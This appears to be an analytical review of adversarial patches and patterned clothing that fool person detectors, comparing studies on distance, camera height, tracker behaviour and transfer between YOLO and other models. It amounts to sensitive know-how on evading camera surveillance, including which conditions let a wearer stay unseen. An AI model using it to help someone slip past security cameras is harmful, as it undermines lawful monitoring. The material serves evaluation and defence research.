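The results for the picture of the person are the most relevant to person detection. With the overlapping patch facing the camera, YOLOv5's confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.19. Turning the patch by 30 degrees in the image plane raised the confidence to about 0.5, and turning it sideways by 60 degrees raised it to about 0.6. These tests used a flat patch on a flat picture, while a walking person adds folds, changing poses and changing distance.

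### Patterns on clothing

Xu and colleagues moved the pattern from cardboard to a T-shirt. To record how cloth deforms, they filmed people moving in a shirt with a printed chessboard and followed the corners of its squares from frame to frame. A thin plate spline, a standard formula for bending an image smoothly, then gave the displacement of every other point p = (φ, ψ):

Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + Σᵢ cᵢ U(‖p̂ᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r.

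The formula applies separately to horizontal and vertical displacement. The first three terms shift, stretch or skew the whole cloth, and each term in the sum adds a bend around one tracked corner p̂ᵢ. The optimisation averaged over these deformations and the usual changes in size, angle and brightness.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues computed one pattern without the cloth model and another with the 2019 KU Leuven method, and printed both on the same kind of shirt. The attack success rates on YOLOv2 were:

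| Pattern on the shirt | Digital | Filmed, all scenes | Filmed indoors | Filmed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven method | 24% | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Without cloth model | 48% | 37% | 39% | 36% |
| With cloth model | 74% | 57% | 64% | 47% |

The cloth model helped in both the digital and the filmed tests, but the gap between them was wider with the model (17 points) than without it (11 points). Not all of this gap comes from printing and filming, because some of the filmed scenes had people and places that were not in the digital test.

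A frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 missed the wearer but found a companion in normal clothes. The detection threshold was 0.7, so a wearer with a score of 0.65 counted as missed. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rates would probably have been lower. The 24 per cent for the KU Leuven method is not comparable with the much better result in the original paper, because Xu and colleagues recomputed the patch on their own videos and at a different size.

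The shirt worked best within about 4 metres of the camera and 20 degrees of its line of sight. At 30 degrees its success dropped sharply because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. At one to two metres, the success rate also varied with posture. It was 63 per cent for a person running on the spot, 53 per cent for one crouching and 32 per cent for one sitting, a position that covered more of the shirt.

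DAP, short for dynamic adversarial patch, has a simpler model of cloth. Guesmi and colleagues drew random crease lines across the patch and shifted the pixels along them. The shift is greatest on the line itself and shrinks with the distance d from it, by the factor

1 − d² / (w² + h²),

where w and h are the width and height of the patch. Their loss also rewards similarity to an ordinary picture, such as a dog, so that the shirt attracts less attention.

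The abstract gives a digital success rate of 82.28 per cent and a physical success rate of 65 per cent. The digital figure is for YOLOv7 and the physical one is for YOLOv3-tiny, a small model suited to cameras with little computing power, so the 17-point difference does not measure the loss from printing. Digital success on YOLOv3-tiny was 93.46 per cent, but this is not directly comparable with the 65 per cent either, because the digital rate is 100 minus the mean average precision on still photographs, whereas the physical evaluation counted video frames.

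The 82.28 per cent success rate also comes from a test without creases or other disturbances. When Guesmi and colleagues added these to the image files, YOLOv7's mean average precision rose from 17.72 to 36.67 per cent, which would put the success rate at about 63 per cent by the same calculation. On YOLOv3-tiny it rose only from 6.54 to 15.44 per cent. A rival patch from a generative network fared far worse on that detector, where precision rose from 10.02 to 69.20 per cent, but the test used the kind of creases that DAP had been optimised to withstand.

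The physical test used only one participant, about three metres from the camera, and one video for each patch. The DAP patch was visible in 92.01 per cent of the frames in which the detector missed the participant. This figure depends on how long the patch was in view, so it is not a success rate.

### Five patterns in one test

Success rates from different papers are rarely enough to rank patches. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by testing five patterns under the same conditions. The patterns were their own DePatch, the 2019 KU Leuven patch, the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues, AdvTexture (a 2022 pattern that can cover a whole garment) and T-SEA (a 2023 patch designed to work on several detectors). Three people wore each pattern as a poster on the chest, and YOLOv2 processed the video. A stronger patch has a lower value in the digital column and a higher value in the others.

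| Pattern | Average precision, digital | Success at 1.5 m | Success at 3 m | Success at 4.5 m | Success outdoors | Success, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven patch | 18.6% | 12% | 59% | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| T-shirt pattern | 54.8% | 22% | 67% | 17% | 8% | 32% |
| AdvTexture | 26.0% | 56% | 81% | 17% | 36% | 47% |
| T-SEA | 20.2% | 25% | 46% | 0% | 13% | 29% |
| DePatch | 17.8% | 70% | 90% | 83% | 57% | 80% |

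The digital ranking was a poor guide to how the patches performed on camera. The KU Leuven patch came second in the image files but last on video. The T-shirt pattern was by far the weakest in the files but came third on video. T-SEA was never intended for print, and the T-shirt pattern's digital result may be unfairly low because Xu and colleagues had computed it on different pictures.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the losses to dependence between the parts of a patch. Ordinary optimisation adjusts the whole pattern at once, so damage to one part can disable the rest. To make DePatch, they left out random blocks of the pattern during optimisation, which forced the remaining blocks to work without them. When they blanked out a tenth of each patch in image files, the detector's average precision rose from 33 to 51 per cent for the KU Leuven patch, but only from 20 to 22 per cent for DePatch.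 DePatch's design should also help when a fold or an arm covers part of a shirt.

The 80 per cent figure is still generous. Each condition has 108 frames, but these come from three people, and neighbouring frames of a video look much alike. Cheng and colleagues also counted a frame as a success when the box was in the wrong place, though a misplaced box can still trigger an alarm. They acknowledge that their patch sometimes moves the box instead of removing it.

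### Distance and movement

Bagley and colleagues made tests more repeatable by replacing the wearer with six life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities and the print with a screen that could show each pattern in exactly the same position. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, they varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres and the viewing angle by up to 45 degrees to either side. The patches generally became less effective with distance, but erratically, with large jumps between neighbouring distances. Some patches still worked at steep angles. With real people who moved and turned, the patches failed in most of the positions shown. Because the patterns were shown on a screen, the laboratory results leave out the losses that ink and cloth cause in a worn pattern.

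*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a comparison of defences, also found that patches work best at close range. Researchers filmed a printed patch with an iPhone 16 Pro, and the detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Stronger light also weakened the attack, which it did not do in most of the Graz tests with the overlapping patch.

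In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove towards a standing person with an A4 patch on the chest, starting 20 metres away and recording at 1,280 by 720 pixels. YOLOv4-tiny missed the person continuously only over the last 4 metres. This lasted more than two seconds, which implies that the car averaged less than about 7 kilometres an hour over that stretch. With a blank sheet instead of the patch, the detector's confidence stayed above 0.9. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested patches on volunteers, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patches worked best head-on and at 1 to 1.5 metres, closer than most people come to a camera mounted on a pole.

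These tests suggest that a sheet on the chest loses its effect by the time the wearer is a few metres from the camera. Because the tests differ in pattern, detector and camera, they do not establish a common range or isolate the effect of resolution.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite with a pattern that covers most of the clothing. They filmed a person walking from 5 to 30 metres away, and the YOLO detectors' confidence fell further as the distance grew. A larger pattern keeps more pixels at any distance. A distant person is also harder to detect even without a patch, so a smaller drop in confidence brings the score below the threshold. Poor light alone shortened the range at which the detectors reliably found a person in normal clothes by 2 to 5 metres.

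Movement weakened even this pattern. In ten videos, YOLOv5 found the wearer in 9 per cent of frames when the wearer was standing, 36 per cent when walking and 16 per cent when running, compared with 100 per cent in normal clothes. With AdvTexture, the rate rose from 8 per cent when standing to 53 per cent when walking. At 3 metres, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 missed the wearer from most sides, but the attack almost never succeeded from a few directions behind the wearer.

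Huang and colleagues also provide one of the better-matched comparisons between digital and physical tests, because they used the same confidence and overlap thresholds in both. Their attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in 89.85 per cent of cases in the digital test and 74.8 per cent in the physical one.

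## Elevated cameras and the step from missed frames to missed alarms

Huang and colleagues point out that most printed patches are designed for a camera that faces the wearer at street level. A city camera usually hangs several metres above the pavement and points down. It also films continuously, so someone who crosses its view appears in dozens or hundreds of frames, and in some systems a single detection is enough for an alert. A patch that hides its wearer in three out of four images may therefore achieve very little or quite a lot against such a camera, depending on the viewing angle, whether the misses come in long runs, and the rule that triggers the alarm.

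### The view from above

A camera looking down at an angle θ below the horizontal sees a standing person's height shortened by roughly the factor cos θ, while their width stays the same. The loss of height is under 2 per cent at 10 degrees, 29 per cent at 45 degrees and half at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, a sheet 40 centimetres square held upright on the chest looks only 20 centimetres high and covers half as many pixels as it would from the front at the same distance. At steep angles, the head and shoulders also start to cover the upper chest.

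People also often appear small in the frame. The camera that Huang and colleagues used captures 1,920 pixels across a horizontal field of view of 87.6 degrees. If it is mounted 5 metres up, a person 1.75 metres tall appears about 210 pixels tall from 5 metres away and fewer than 60 from 30 metres. When the frame is scaled down to a detector input 640 pixels wide, those heights fall to about 70 and 19 pixels.

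*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians, none wearing a patch, by cause. Low contrast was not clearly linked to low detection scores, but the familiar problems of small size and occlusion did appear. A high camera can therefore weaken both the patch and the detector, and we can't tell from geometry alone which it weakens more.

Simulation results are mixed. Huang and colleagues rendered people wearing their AdvSerial pattern, using a virtual camera 10 metres away that moved in an arc from the front, over the head, to the back. The attack succeeded almost always up to 60 degrees, then dropped to about 57 per cent between 80 and 90 degrees, where the head hides much of the torso. They advise operators that cameras tilted by more than 45 degrees offer some natural resistance, but their results show no drop in attack success until 60 degrees.

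Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, compared five patterns at angles from 40 to 70 degrees. All five hid people better at 70 degrees than at 40. AdvTexture's success rate rose from 67.1 to 91.7 per cent, and that of FnFAttack, the weakest pattern, rose from 7.3 to 52.5 per cent. The comparison did not include ordinary clothing, but such a large gain for the weakest pattern is probably because YOLOv3 misses more people from above whatever they wear. If so, a steep camera would be a poor safeguard, because it would replace misses caused by patches with ordinary ones.

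The head also matters more when the camera is elevated. Zhou and colleagues filmed people in printed clothing from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres. YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2 per cent of frames when the outfit included a patterned hat, and in 61.7 per cent without the hat.

### A surveillance camera at 3 and 5 metres

The most detailed test with a real surveillance camera is in a July 2026 preprint by Huang and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing. They filmed people wearing the AdvSerial pattern, which covers most of the clothing, with a Hikvision camera that records 25 frames a second. The camera was mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors. People stood or walked 5 to 30 metres away, so the outdoor camera filmed them at a downward angle of about 9.5 to 45 degrees. A frame counted as a miss if the detector gave the wrong label, a confidence of 0.5 or less, or a box whose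 overlap with the true one was 0.5 or less.

The physical success rate of 74.8 per cent on YOLOv5 is based on 525 pictures, and the confidence fell below the threshold in 392 of them. The mean confidence was 39.38 per cent, compared with 84.30 per cent in normal clothes. In the distance test in good light, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly stayed below the threshold, while YOLOv5 still produced sporadic correct detections. These detections lower the success rate only slightly, but any one of them may be enough to trigger an alarm that needs only one box.

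It is unclear how much of the result is due to camera height. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the indoor and outdoor success rates and averaged them, but camera height was not the only difference between the two settings. In their test from all sides, the person was 3 metres away horizontally from a camera 5 metres up, so the line from the camera to the person's feet sloped at 59 degrees, well outside the range given for the main set-up. YOLOv5 missed the wearer more than 80 per cent of the time from the front and sides, and less often from some directions behind.

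The weather tests were all simulated, with 3,600 images per pattern, distances of 8 to 12 metres and a fixed angle of 60 degrees. The table shows the pattern computed on YOLOv5.

| Simulated conditions | Missed in normal clothing | Missed in AdvSerial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 34.6% | 29.0 points |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 66.7% | 36.1 points |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 27.8% | 20.8 points |
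| Fog | 26.4% | 69.4% | 43.1 points |
| Fog and rain | 13.9% | 68.1% | 54.2 points |

At night, the detector missed two thirds of the people wearing the pattern, but it also missed almost a third of those in normal clothing. The pattern's effect increased most in fog combined with rain. The sunny-day success rate of 35 per cent is surprisingly low, because in the same paper's earlier simulation AdvSerial almost always succeeded at angles up to 60 degrees, including about the same camera angle. The two simulations differ in lighting and rendering, and perhaps in the detector.

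### How missed frames add up

Suppose a system raises an alert as soon as the detector draws one box in a forbidden area. If the detector misses a person with probability m in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance of staying unseen for n frames is mⁿ. At 25 frames a second and a miss rate of 90 per cent, the chance of staying unseen for one second is 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent. At a miss rate of 75 per cent, it is below 0.1 per cent. YOLOv5 missed a person walking in AdvSerial in 64 per cent of frames, which would make the chance about 1 in 60,000.

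The number of frames the software analyses matters as much as the patch. If it analyses only five frames a second to save computing power, the chance of missing a person for a full second rises from 7 to 59 per cent when the miss rate per frame is 90 per cent, and from under 0.1 to 24 per cent when the miss rate is 75 per cent.

Real frames are not independent, however. Neighbouring frames are 40 milliseconds apart, and a pedestrian moves only about 6 centimetres in that time. The light, the background, the angle and the folds in the shirt hardly change, so a detector that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019) make this point about vehicles in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, and propose giving each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist from one moment to the next.

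*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a similar two-state model to generate gaps with a chosen average duration. If the average gap lasts L frames, the next frame after a miss is also a miss with probability 1 − 1/L, and the chance of n misses in a row is

P = m · (1 − 1/L)ⁿ⁻¹.

Independence is the special case in which the average gap lasts 10 frames at a miss rate of 90 per cent, or 4 frames at 75 per cent. Longer gaps change the result completely:

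| Share of frames missed | Unseen for one second, independent misses | Average gap of 1 second | Average gap of 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 34% | 55% |
| 75% | under 0.1% | 28% | 46% |

When gaps are long, the two miss rates give nearly the same result, and the average length of a gap matters more than the share of frames missed. Longer crossings still make detection more likely. Even with a miss rate of 90 per cent and gaps averaging two seconds, someone who takes seven seconds to cross the area has about a 3 per cent chance of staying unseen.

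The clips filmed by Zhou and colleagues show how strongly missed frames can be correlated. Each clip lasted about three seconds and had about 180 frames. The detector missed the person in 86.2 per cent of frames. If those misses were independent, only about two clips in a trillion would have no detection at all, but 19 of the 48 clips (39.6 per cent) had none. Independent misses would produce that rate if each clip had only about six frames. Part of the reason for the correlation must be that the person was hard to detect throughout some clips, perhaps because of the direction of view.

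The same clips also show that a frame-by-frame success rate can be a poor guide to how often a person goes undetected for a whole clip. When Zhou and colleagues optimised the clothing for single frames instead of sequences, the share of missed frames fell only from 86.2 to 71.3 per cent, but the share of clips with no detection fell from 39.6 to 4.2 per cent.

Huang and colleagues measured detection gaps at a simulated crossing with the camera 4.5 metres up. In half of the sequences, YOLOv2's longest gap was at most about 11 frames (0.4 seconds at 25 frames a second), and the longest overall was about 29 frames (1.2 seconds). The researchers call these gaps sustained failures, and they were longer than those caused by other patterns. But unless the sequences were very short, a system that alerts on the first detection would have flagged most of these people quickly.

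### How trackers bridge a gap or drop a path

Many systems alert only after a tracker has established a path, so that a litter bin briefly mistaken for a person does not set off an alarm. The tracker predicts where each tracked person will be in the next frame and looks for a detection box that overlaps the prediction. If it finds none, it continues the path on predictions alone for a while.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), a study of self-driving cars, describes two tracker settings. The hit count is the number of successive frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker opens a path. The reserved age is the number of frames without a match after which the tracker deletes the path. The paper cites recommended values of 0.2 seconds for the hit count and 2 seconds for the reserved age, or 5 and 50 frames at 25 frames a second.

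A patch has to cause 50 misses in a row to make the system lose a person it is already tracking. If the detector misses the person in 90 per cent of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance of this in any given two seconds is 0.5 per cent. Jia and colleagues assumed 30 frames a second, and therefore 60 misses, and concluded that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate of at least 98 per cent.

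The hit count helps a person the tracker has not yet picked up. At a miss rate of 75 per cent, the detector finds the person in one frame in four on average. If misses are independent, the chance of five successive detections within one second is under 2 per cent. The patch would therefore almost never prevent an alarm for a full second if a single box triggers the alarm, but it usually would if the system waits for five boxes in a row. Correlation between misses weakens both conclusions, because long gaps are more likely to outlast the reserved age and long runs of detections are more likely to reach the hit count.

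Some trackers estimate the probability that an object still exists instead of counting missed frames. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a car whose estimated probability of existing is 99.9 per cent before the detector misses it three times in a row. If the tracker models misses as independent, each with a probability of 5 per cent, the estimate drops to 11 per cent. If it models misses as coming in runs, the estimate stays at 87.5 per cent, and the tracker is more likely to add the next detection to the car's existing path.

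A patch can also disrupt a tracked path by moving the detection box. Jia and colleagues altered image files so that the detector missed the real box and reported one slightly to the side. The tracker calculated a false speed from this box and followed its prediction away from the object. Three altered frames were enough in nearly 100 per cent of cases, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded in at most 25 per cent. The test used driving videos and a pattern fitted to each frame, so it does not show that a printed shirt can do the same, but evaluators should not dismiss displaced boxes as harmless.

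Huang and colleagues ran four trackers on simulated sequences. The table gives the share of tracking failures and the longest loss in frames.

| Tracker | Failures, normal clothing | Failures, AdvSerial | Longest loss, normal clothing | Longest loss, AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% | 56.7% | 10 | 74 |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% | 89.5% | 8 | 47 |
| QDTrack | 14.6% | 29.2% | 13 | 13 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6 | 8 |

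DeepSORT links boxes by predicted position and appearance, and a loss of 74 frames would exceed a two-second limit on keeping lost tracks. ByteTrack failed most often, even though it also uses low-scoring boxes, which should help against a patch that only weakens a detection. Huang and colleagues explain that the scores fell below even its lower limit. They attribute QDTrack's better result to its use of information from earlier frames, though a different detector inside it could also be the reason. SiamRPN++ follows a target's appearance without a person detector, but it needs a starting box from another source, so it cannot find new arrivals by itself.

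Long gaps and frequent gaps can affect alarms differently. AdvReal, an earlier pattern from the same group, broke DeepSORT's paths 22.4 times on average, compared with 5.3 times for AdvSerial, but the longest loss it caused was only 39 frames. Many short breaks could disrupt a loitering alarm, which times how long one path stays in an area, without affecting a one-box alarm.

Covering part of the body does not seem to be enough to break a person's tracked path. In *PapMOT* (2025), a study of patches against trackers, people carried a plain white or black sheet or an ordinary photograph, each 50 centimetres square. The tracker followed each person under the same identity number throughout the video.

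### Why success rates from different papers do not compare

The control garments in the AdvSerial tests show how much a result can depend on the definition of a miss. Huang and colleagues dressed the figures in plain white and counted how often this "attack" on YOLOv2 succeeded as they raised the overlap a box needs to count as correct.

| Required overlap (IoU) | Plain white | AdvSerial | Difference |
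|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.29% | 89.71% | 75.42 points |
| 0.5 | 16.95% | 89.71% | 72.76 points |
| 0.7 | 42.29% | 91.81% | 49.52 points |
| 0.9 | 98.86% | 99.43% | 0.57 points |

At a threshold of 0.9, a white garment appears to hide almost everybody because YOLOv2 hardly ever draws a box that exact, but an intrusion alarm would still go off. At 0.5, comparison with the controls shows that the pattern has a large effect beyond the detector's ordinary errors. A paper that reported only the 0.9 results, without a control, could claim 99 per cent success for any T-shirt. The baseline can be high at moderate settings too. In another test by Huang and colleagues, on a driving dataset with a detector that combines images from several views and times, people without any patch counted as successful attacks in 36 per cent of cases.

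AdvTexture is a good example because several groups have tested it as a rival to their own pattern:

| Test of AdvTexture | Detector | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, simulated | YOLOv2 | 40% |
| Cheng and colleagues, filmed | YOLOv2 | 47% |
| Zhou and colleagues, rendered from above | YOLOv3 | 81% |
| Huang and colleagues, filmed, walking | YOLOv5 | 47% |
| Huang and colleagues, filmed, standing | YOLOv5 | 92% |

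Zhou and colleagues counted a miss only when the confidence was below 0.3 or the overlap below 0.1, which is a harder test for the attacker than the 0.5 used for both at Beihang. They still measured twice the miss rate of the Beihang simulation. The detector, camera angle and pattern version also differ, and the published figures are not enough to separate these effects. *AdvTiles* (2026), a preprint from August, reports more than 90 per cent success at most viewing angles for printed camouflage clothing, but for the same reason this does not show that it is stronger than AdvSerial at 75 per cent.

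All the evidence for AdvSerial comes from the group that designed it. The closest outside evidence is a test by Zhou and colleagues, who filmed a different pattern of their own design. Two of the YOLO models in the Beihang tests date from 2017 and 2018, and the newer ones are the smallest versions of their series, with less capacity than the models a server could run. The preprint reports 3,696 test images per pattern, but the percentages in its table of control garments fit a set of 525. It also claims an effect up to 40 metres, although its distance test ends at 30. Huang and colleagues concede that systems which smooth strongly over time or combine many frames might resist the pattern.

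*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) reviews this research and argues that tests should report how long a failure lasts and whether it persists when the camera or distance changes. It describes five stages of testing, from digital tests on single frames to tests of systems with several kinds of sensor, and finds that most papers stop at the early stages.

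Buyers of video analytics have had a more suitable measure for years. The British Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes a test library that scores software on alarm events, such as a person entering the empty strip between two security fences. The software has to report the event and keep false alarms low, and its score does not depend on the number of frames in which it drew a box. False alarms count less against a system that only marks recordings for later review than against one that requires an operator to react at once. In such a test, a patch would succeed only if it prevented the alarm.

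## Whether a patch made for one detector fools another

Most of the success rates so far come from tests in which the attacker computed the pattern on the same detector that later processed the pictures. Someone outside a police force or transport operator can seldom do this. They may guess that a camera network runs a YOLO model, but not which version or size, or whether the supplier has retrained it. The attack then depends on transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on a detector it wasn't computed on, and it can fool that detector much less often. Huang and colleagues computed their AdvSerial pattern on YOLOv2. In simulated views of people wearing it, YOLOv2 missed about 897 of 1,000 people, while YOLOv8n, the smallest version of the 2023 model YOLOv8, missed about 362.

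### What two detectors have in common

A patch computed on one detector often affects another, even though separately trained networks have different weights. This is probably because both learned to find people from the same pictures and so rely on similar contours and colours. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* cites an earlier experiment in which attacks on object detectors transferred better the more training data the two models shared. It also cites a comparison of image classifiers in which attacks transferred more easily between similar architectures.

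In published tests, the detector used to make a patch and the detectors it is tried on have usually been trained on the same data. All eight detectors that Huang and colleagues attacked were trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs. Bayer and colleagues tried patches computed on YOLOv10 on 21 YOLO models that were also trained on COCO, and they call their test "gray box" because of this shared training data.

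Training two detectors on the same images does not guarantee that a patch made for one will fool the other. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), car-mounted patches computed on YOLOv2 had no effect on Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which were also trained on COCO but have a different architecture. They fooled YOLOv3, which is more similar to YOLOv2, in only 10.5 to 13.8 per cent of cases. They worked well from one range of viewing angles and poorly from the side of the car.

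Public weights link an attacker's model more closely to a supplier's product, because a product retrained from them starts from the same learned features that the attacker can download. None of the transfer tests discussed here measured how much of a patch's effect survives such retraining. In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested a more drastic change by training detectors from scratch, again on COCO. Their YOLOv2 patch lowered average precision for people to 10.7 per cent on the public model and 7.5 per cent on the new one, so training from scratch gave no protection. Their YOLOv3 patch lowered it to 17.8 per cent on the public model but only to 36.1 per cent on the new one. With a grey sheet instead of the YOLOv3 patch, average precision was 65.6 per cent on the public model and 57.5 per cent on the new one, so the computed pattern lost more than half of its additional effect on the new model.

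The attack also worked on models trained on different pictures. Wu and colleagues tested their COCO patches on models trained on Pascal VOC, an older and smaller collection, and found these models less robust than the ones trained on COCO.

### The July 2026 tests on newer YOLO models

Huang and colleagues tested eight patterns computed on YOLOv2 on the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. Six were earlier designs, including the KU Leuven patch, AdvTexture and T-SEA, and a seventh was the group's own AdvReal. With AdvSerial, recall was 63.81 per cent on YOLOv8n, 67.05 per cent on YOLOv10n and 92.38 per cent on YOLOv12n. The table converts recall into people found per 1,000 views.

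| Pattern | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier designs | 920–983 | 928–977 | 947–983 |
| AdvReal | 829 | 859 | 926 |
| AdvSerial | 638 | 670 | 924 |

The six earlier designs may have had no effect on the newer models. The comparison does not include ordinary clothing, and in the same paper's other simulation YOLOv2 missed 17 per cent of figures dressed in plain white. Even with the most effective of the six designs, YOLOv8n missed only 80 people per 1,000, and it would probably have missed some of them anyway.

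AdvSerial clearly transferred to two of the three models. If YOLOv8n also missed the wearer in 36 per cent of video frames, in gaps averaging one second, it would miss the wearer for the whole of any given second about 14 per cent of the time. On YOLOv12n, AdvSerial and AdvReal differ by two people per 1,000, which would be one picture in a test set of 525.

AdvSerial leads AdvReal by 19 percentage points on both YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n, and YOLOv10n found more wearers than YOLOv8n did. These figures do not support Huang and colleagues' claim that AdvSerial's advantage is even greater on YOLOv10n because that model does without non-maximum suppression and so has no spare candidate boxes to fall back on. YOLOv12n relies far more than the other two on attention, which relates distant parts of a picture to each other. That may have helped it, but the models also differ in other ways, so the test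 cannot isolate the effect of attention.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Design of Adversarial Attack Scheme Based on YOLOv8 Object Detector*, state that attacks designed for earlier models are ineffective against YOLOv8. That fits the first row of the table, but it applies more to old patterns than to old methods. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports that the KU Leuven method, apparently applied afresh to each detector, reduced YOLOv8's mean average precision to 16.24, on a scale where its detections without a patch count as 100. An attacker who recomputes the pattern on a newer public model therefore does not need a patch made for a 2017 detector to transfer.

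Model size also affects transfer. *Network transferability* tested 280 patches on 28 detectors with public COCO weights. Patches made for larger models usually transferred better, and the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were also harder to fool with patches from other families. The July figures all concern the smallest versions, so they may overstate the risk to a city that runs a large model on a server.

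### Transfer between different architectures

Huang and colleagues also exchanged patterns between YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and two detectors of other kinds. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. Deformable DETR (D-DETR) uses a transformer, a network built around attention. Within the YOLO family, transfer was strong, and a pattern made on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87.05 per cent of cases. Between families it depended heavily on the direction:

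| Pattern made on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74.10–74.67% |

The lowest of these figures amounts to no effect, because Faster R-CNN also missed about 5 to 6 per cent of people in plain white, grey or randomly coloured clothing.

Their explanation is that a pattern exploits behaviour specific to one family of detectors, and is weaker against others because their output layers and training objectives differ. This could account for the drop from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, but not for the asymmetry between YOLO and D-DETR, since the difference between two detectors is the same in both directions. Part of the reason may be that the YOLO models are easier to fool, as YOLOv2 missed about three times as many people in plain white as Faster R-CNN did. It is also possible that fooling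 D-DETR requires the optimisation to disrupt cues that many detectors share, while a YOLO model can be fooled through a weakness of its own.

The Faster R-CNN figures also conflict with another result in the same paper. The maximum success rate given for YOLO patterns against Faster R-CNN is 29.90 per cent, but in the comparison with older designs, the AdvSerial pattern made on YOLOv2 succeeded in 79.24 per cent of cases. The paper does not explain the difference. The older designs reached 20 to 30 per cent in that comparison, so the lower range is credible for them, but it is unclear how well AdvSerial transfers to Faster R-CNN.

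Other groups found both asymmetries reversed. In the image-file tests by Wu and colleagues, patches made on YOLO transferred well to Faster R-CNN, while most patches made on Faster R-CNN were much weaker against YOLO. The YOLOv2 patch lowered the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5 per cent, while a grey sheet lowered it to 50.0. In *Network transferability*, patches made on RT-DETR, another transformer detector, were among the worst at fooling other models. Those patches were flat squares pasted onto photographs, whereas AdvSerial covers most of the clothing, and RT-DETR and D-DETR are different models. The Beihang weather simulation gives the high D-DETR figure some support, since the D-DETR pattern caused more misses than the YOLOv5 pattern in all five conditions. But this is one group's result for one transformer model, and it doesn't establish that patterns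 made on transformers generally transfer well.

### Why other studies report stronger transfer

TriPatch, the method in the April 2026 paper *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches*, appears to transfer much better than AdvSerial. A patch made on YOLOv2 reduced mean average precision to 12.35 on YOLOv8, 15.67 on YOLOv9 and 44.25 on Faster R-CNN, again from 100 for pictures without a patch. The paper's text contradicts the heading of its results table about which detector is the target. These values follow the text, which is more plausible because, if the heading were right, the patch made on Faster R-CNN would be the second weakest of eight against Faster R-CNN itself.

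TriPatch's loss rewards low confidence, misplaced boxes, and high-scoring boxes that spread apart. The last two lower average precision even when the boxes still mark the person, so YOLOv8's average precision of 12.35 does not mean that it missed 88 per cent of the people.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* shows how far mean average precision can diverge from actual misses. In its examples with a T-SEA patch, mean average precision fell almost to zero, although the detector did not completely miss anyone. The detector sometimes split one person into several small boxes or drew a box around only the upper body. The usual attack success rate can also diverge from actual misses.

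The paper therefore proposes a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them, and a picture counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. By this measure, the paper's own attack, computed on a single detector, succeeded against other detectors in at most 52 per cent of pictures. Counting by picture makes success easier in crowded scenes, where hiding one person out of ten is enough.

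In *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* (2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, patches succeeded on average in 78.86 per cent of cases against YOLOv8 models and in more than 65 per cent when transferred between YOLOv8 variants, which were different sizes of one model. The targets were aircraft, which are rigid, whereas a person's moving arms can cover the patch. The patches were designed to cause false detections as well as missed ones. *Network transferability* found that patches against people transferred poorly when made for the two smallest YOLOv8 models, so the 65 per cent is not a reliable figure for pedestrians even within YOLOv8.

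| Study | Target and test | Transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | People in patterned clothing, simulated | YOLOv2 to YOLOv8n | 36% of people missed |
| *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* | People in photographs, patch pasted in | YOLOv2 to YOLOv8 | Mean average precision 12.35 out of 100 |
| *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* | People in photographs, patch pasted in | One detector to others | At least one person without any box in up to 52% of pictures |
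| *Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Powered Object Detection in Low-Altitude Defense* | Aircraft | Between sizes of YOLOv8 | Success above 65% |

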